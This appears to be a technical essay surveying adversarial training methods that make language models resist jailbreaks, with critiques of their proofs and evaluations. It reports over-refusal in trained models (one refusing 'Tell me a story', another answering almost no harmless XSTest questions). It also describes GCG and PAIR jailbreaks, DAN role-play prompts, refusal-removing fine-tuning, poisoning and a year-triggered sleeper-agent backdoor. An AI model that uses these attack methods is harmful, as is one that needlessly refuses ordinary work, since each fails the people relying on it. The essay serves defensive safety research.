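*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes the suffix attack, a common set of options in which the attacker appends a fixed number of tokens to a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can't search them directly, because a small gradient step from one token doesn't lead to another token. The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack uses gradients to pick candidate replacement tokens and runs the model to test them.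 R2D2, an adversarial training method that Mazeika and colleagues built on GCG, runs the model 2,565 times and computes five gradients to make one adversarial example.

Other attacks rewrite the whole request. In PAIR, a second language model revises a prompt again and again in response to the target's answers.

The loss is also harder to define. Many attacks maximise the probability of one harmful response ŷ, but this is a surrogate, because the model might give the same harmful information in other words while ŷ stays improbable. Evaluators therefore have the model generate a full response, which a judge, usually another language model, classifies as harmful or harmless.

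The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked their judge by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it marked as successful may have failed. An unreliable judge can make the measured attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) too high or too low, whereas measured robust accuracy on images can only be too high.

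### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker add a perturbation δ to these numbers, with a budget of ε for each token. The perturbed embeddings usually correspond to no real words, but the attacker can now search by gradient steps. The learner then solves

min over θ of the average of [ −log f(y | x + δ*) + log f(ŷ | x + δ*) ], where δ* maximises f(ŷ | x + δ)

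Here y is a fixed refusal and ŷ is a harmful answer. The first term rewards the learner for making the refusal more likely, and the second for making the harmful answer less likely.

The two players' objectives aren't exact opposites. Suppose one perturbation gives the refusal a probability of 0.5 and the harmful answer 0.3, while a second gives them 0.1 and 0.2. The attacker picks the first because it makes the harmful answer more likely, but the learner's loss is −0.51 under the first and 0.69 under the second. The problem is therefore bilevel, and Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to BETA-AT.

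A learner could also satisfy this objective by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues propose two remedies. CAT adds ordinary training on helpful conversations and weakens the incentive to reduce either term of the objective once that term is low enough. CAPO compares the model with its original version. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer have risen since training began, with the perturbation applied only to the new model. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², so with β = 0.25 the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds have risen by a factor of about 7.4, and it increases if h rises further.

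The perturbations in embedding attacks are too small to reproduce every discrete attack, so these attacks are not a true relaxation, although they are often described as one. A true relaxation would be a larger, smoother set that is easier to search and contains every discrete attack, so its worst loss would bound the loss under any jailbreak. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of a token's embedding. Two embeddings of average size at right angles to each other are 1.41 times that size apart, so replacing one token with the other far exceeds the limit. A suffix also adds new tokens, which no perturbation of the existing ones can do. Only experiments can show whether robustness to embedding attacks carries over to real prompts.

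### Robustness, refusals and cost

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that robustness to continuous perturbations carried over to discrete attacks in many cases. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 training and 10% after CAT. No attack succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO, although PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT version. Fine-tuning Gemma with the CAPO loss but without perturbations gave no robustness, so the perturbations seem to matter. However, the evaluation used only 40 harmful requests, and zero successes in 40 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

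Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the embedding-attack loss can stand in for the GCG loss. This needs more evidence, because the p-value they report, 0.0075, is what a correlation of this size gives with only four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the model's internal activations instead, a method called latent adversarial training. They expect these activations to represent more abstract features than the embeddings do. PGD perturbs the activations at several layers, each within its own Euclidean budget, to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. The table shows attack success rates (%) on Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives results for refusal training with perturbations of both embeddings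 and activations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of harmful answers, with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, while adding perturbations made it less vulnerable to every attack. The model lost little general ability. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

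Both methods need much less computation than R2D2, but how much less depends on the measure. Xhonneux and colleagues report 299 times fewer passes through the model over a whole CAPO training run. Sheshadri and colleagues report over 700 times fewer passes for their method, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

Robustness figures mean little if the model also refuses harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely. It also complied more often with harmful requests when they were phrased politely, so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing. Standard tests of ability didn't reveal the problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation. Without it, the model didn't behave as a chatbot and rarely refused.

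Latent adversarial training may have a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of their harmless requests. But Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, applied the method to two other models and tested them on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Compliance fell from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5 7B. Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and badly chosen settings could have caused the near-total drop on Llama. Even so, the result shows that the method can produce a model that looks very safe but answers almost none of these harmless questions.

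Later research tries to explain and improve the transfer from embeddings to words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified model, with linear attention and a linear embedding layer, that infers a rule from examples in its prompt. In training, the attacker perturbs the embeddings of those examples, and in testing it perturbs the last few examples themselves. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this analysis helps explain the transfer and suggests a regulariser that improves training. The same paper describes a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training against suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes quadratically longer. It also describes MixAT, which adds some discrete attacks to continuous training at a similar running time.

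### Zero-sum self-play

An attacker can also be a language model that learns to write jailbreaks while the defender learns to resist them. The attacker's prompts stay readable, and because it samples them at random, it plays a mixed strategy.

In Self-RedTeam, a method from Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make it harder to classify. The defender sees only the rewritten version and responds to it. A judge model then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gains reward for a harmless response, for refusing a harmful prompt and for answering a harmless prompt, and it loses the same amounts when it does the opposite. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's. In addition to this zero-sum reward,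 both roles earn a bonus for correct formatting, and the attacker earns one for preserving the harmful or harmless intent of the original request.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game between attacker and defender, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, and that any safe answer, including a refusal, scores at least 0. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always score −1. The defender could then score higher by refusing every prompt, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

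The proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their answers. Suppose there are two prompts. The defender's best possible score on the first is 0.05. On the second, it gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time, scoring −1, and otherwise scores 0.2, for an average of 0.08. The attacker always sends the first prompt because the second would give the defender a higher score. Changing its answers to the second prompt would not improve the defender's score, since it never receives that prompt. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would sometimes answer the second prompt unsafely.

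Liu and colleagues treat the extra bonuses as soft versions of constraints on the two players, and claim that the theorem still applies to the constrained game. However, the proof relies on the policy of refusing everything, which one of their constraints rules out by forbidding the defender from refusing harmless requests. Assuming that some permitted policy is always safe could repair the argument, but this requires a defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

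The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training. The rate was much lower on other prompts. For Qwen2.5 7B, training reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, from 86.4% to 48.9%, and under PAIR from 30.5% to 18.5%. Because the trained model still fails on almost half of WildJailbreak, it has not reached the safe equilibrium in the theorem.

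Self-play may still be a better way to train. When both methods included the same extra training on ordinary conversations, harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded against Qwen2.5 14B 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after training on fixed prompts. For the 7B model, the two methods were about equal on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, at 16.1% and 15.9%. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. Self-play made training 44–48% longer before the conversational data were added.

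### Games that are not zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the zero-sum objective makes the attacker's task too easy. Their defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. Suppose the judge scores both behaviors from 0 to 1. If the attacker gets the defender to answer a harmful request with gibberish, the reply scores 0 for deflection, the same as a harmful answer, so a zero-sum attacker is rewarded equally for either. The defender's training then goes into learning to avoid gibberish.

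Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests and deflects harmless ones, so the attacker no longer gets a reward for gibberish. As with the margin objective for image classifiers, the attacker maximizes the relevant error instead of the negative of the learner's reward. The attacker and defender are separate models, and the judge compares two answers or two prompts at a time instead of scoring each alone. It ranks a rewrite that preserves the meaning of the request above one that changes it.

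Both players also pay a penalty of strength β for moving away from their original behaviour. For a given prompt, this makes the defender's best policy

π*(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original model and R is the defender's reward. If a good and a bad answer start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the bad answer keeps a probability of about 0.005% with β = 0.1, the value used in training, and 27% with β = 1. Unlike Liu and colleagues' theorem, this equilibrium doesn't promise that every answer is safe.

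Paulus and colleagues argue that the game between attacker and defender has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The defender's best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the defender has a single best policy, and the attacker has a single best response to that policy. The argument assumes that each player can set its probabilities separately for every input, but a neural network's parameters affect its behaviour on all inputs.

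It also assumes that the defender knows the original request and whether it was harmful, but the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, so the two players' problems can no longer be solved separately. The rule against changing the meaning of a request reduces this ambiguity, but only as far as the judge can enforce it.

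The table shows Paulus and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. DAN is a set of prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Lower is better except in the last row, which gives the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
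|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR, which writes readable prompts, but no better against GCG, whose suffixes are often unreadable. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame only for readable attacks. They describe the loss of compliance with harmless requests as slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama, since the Llama model trained with AdvGame refused almost a third of them. On XSTest, however, the same model's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

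These results don't isolate the effect of abandoning the zero-sum game. AdvGame also changes the judge, the training algorithm and the number of models, and it was allowed far more computation. Each run could use 16 GPUs for 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours, while Liu and colleagues' runs took roughly 8 to 16 GPU-hours on the same type of chip. A version of AdvGame that scored each answer separately and used an algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's had a success rate of 14.9% on HarmBench, not far below Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. On WildJailbreak the gap was larger, 22.3% compared with 41.1%.

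Training against an adaptive attacker helps, but the quality of the judge and the stability of training seem to matter more. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from learning better jailbreaks, the attack success rate against Qwen rose only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. The rates rose to 14.1% and 30.8% when they scored answers one at a time, and to 19.9% and 49.5% when they generated the training examples with the latest model instead of a running average of recent ones.

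Paulus and colleagues report stable learning curves, but these are weak evidence of an equilibrium, because both models may just have stopped improving. A better test would be to freeze the trained defender and train new attackers against it. If any of them achieved a higher reward than the original attacker after subtracting the same penalty, the pair would not be at equilibrium.

### Fine-tuning after release

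An attacker can further train any model whose weights are public. Paulus and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and a public version of it with the refusals removed. The modified version's success rate on HarmBench was 64.5%, compared with 25.0% for the original. Its MMLU score was only 3.8 points lower, so it kept most of the original's usefulness.

This gives the game a different order of play from ordinary poisoning. The developer first commits to θ, and the attacker then chooses data P and fine-tunes the model on them. Tamper-resistant training tries to choose a θ that stays safe after this response:

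min over θ of [ U(θ) + λ · max over P of A(θ_K(θ, P)) ]

U is the loss on ordinary tasks, and θ_K(θ, P) denotes the parameters after K steps of fine-tuning on the attacker's data P, starting from θ. A measures how harmful the resulting model is, and λ sets the weight the developer gives to that harm. The developer's objective depends on the result of the attacker's training run, so the developer needs a hypergradient, which unrolling can approximate. The developer also has to guess the attacker's data, optimiser and number of steps.

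A model with one parameter shows why resistance to one kind of fine-tuning may not last against another. Suppose the model is most harmful at θ = 1, and the attacker fine-tunes by gradient descent on (θ − 1)² with a step size of 0.1. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to θ = 1. If the developer releases the model at θ = −1 instead of 0, the attacker starts twice as far away but needs only about three more steps. With a step size of 0.5, the attacker reaches θ = 1 in a single step from any starting point. A developer who had simulated only five steps of size 0.1 would have greatly overestimated the protection.

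Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence that a defence can help against fine-tuning it didn't simulate. They combined latent adversarial training with methods that make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, then tried to teach the knowledge back. The perturbations in training changed activations, not weights, yet the model needed substantially more examples to relearn what it had lost. An attacker with enough data could still restore the knowledge.

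### Poisoning and backdoors in language models

Language models learn in several stages, and Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker could poison any of them. Pretraining uses huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning and preference training then use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. An attacker who poisons the pretraining data has to predict the result of a chain of training runs, and the later stages may weaken the poison's effect. Evaluating a single P exactly would mean repeating the whole chain, so solving this bilevel problem is impractical. An experimenter can instead fix the poison in advance and measure the damage, which is a lower bound on what an optimised attack could do.

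At this scale, it also matters whether an attack needs a fixed fraction κ of the training data or a fixed number of documents. A thousand poisoned documents are 0.1% of a million but only 0.0001% of a billion. If the attack needs a κ of 0.1%, the attacker has to supply a million documents to poison the larger dataset. If it needs a fixed number, the larger dataset gives no protection, and a tiny κ does not mean the model is safe.

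Adversarial training may fail to remove a backdoor from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor. If the attacker's search finds harmful prompts that lack the trigger, training penalises the model for behaving badly on those prompts but not on prompts with the trigger, so the model can learn to distinguish the two more sharply.

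Perturbing activations might avoid this problem, because the search can produce the harmful behaviour without finding the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues report that latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively than preference training alone, even when the defender didn't know the trigger. For one backdoor, the perturbations lowered the average reward on ordinary prompts from 3.56 to 3.08, which was still above the original model's 2.64. The defender also needs at least a vague description of the harmful behaviour to guide the search. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the sleeper agent problem, but that claim is too strong for a backdoor whose effect nobody has thought to look for.
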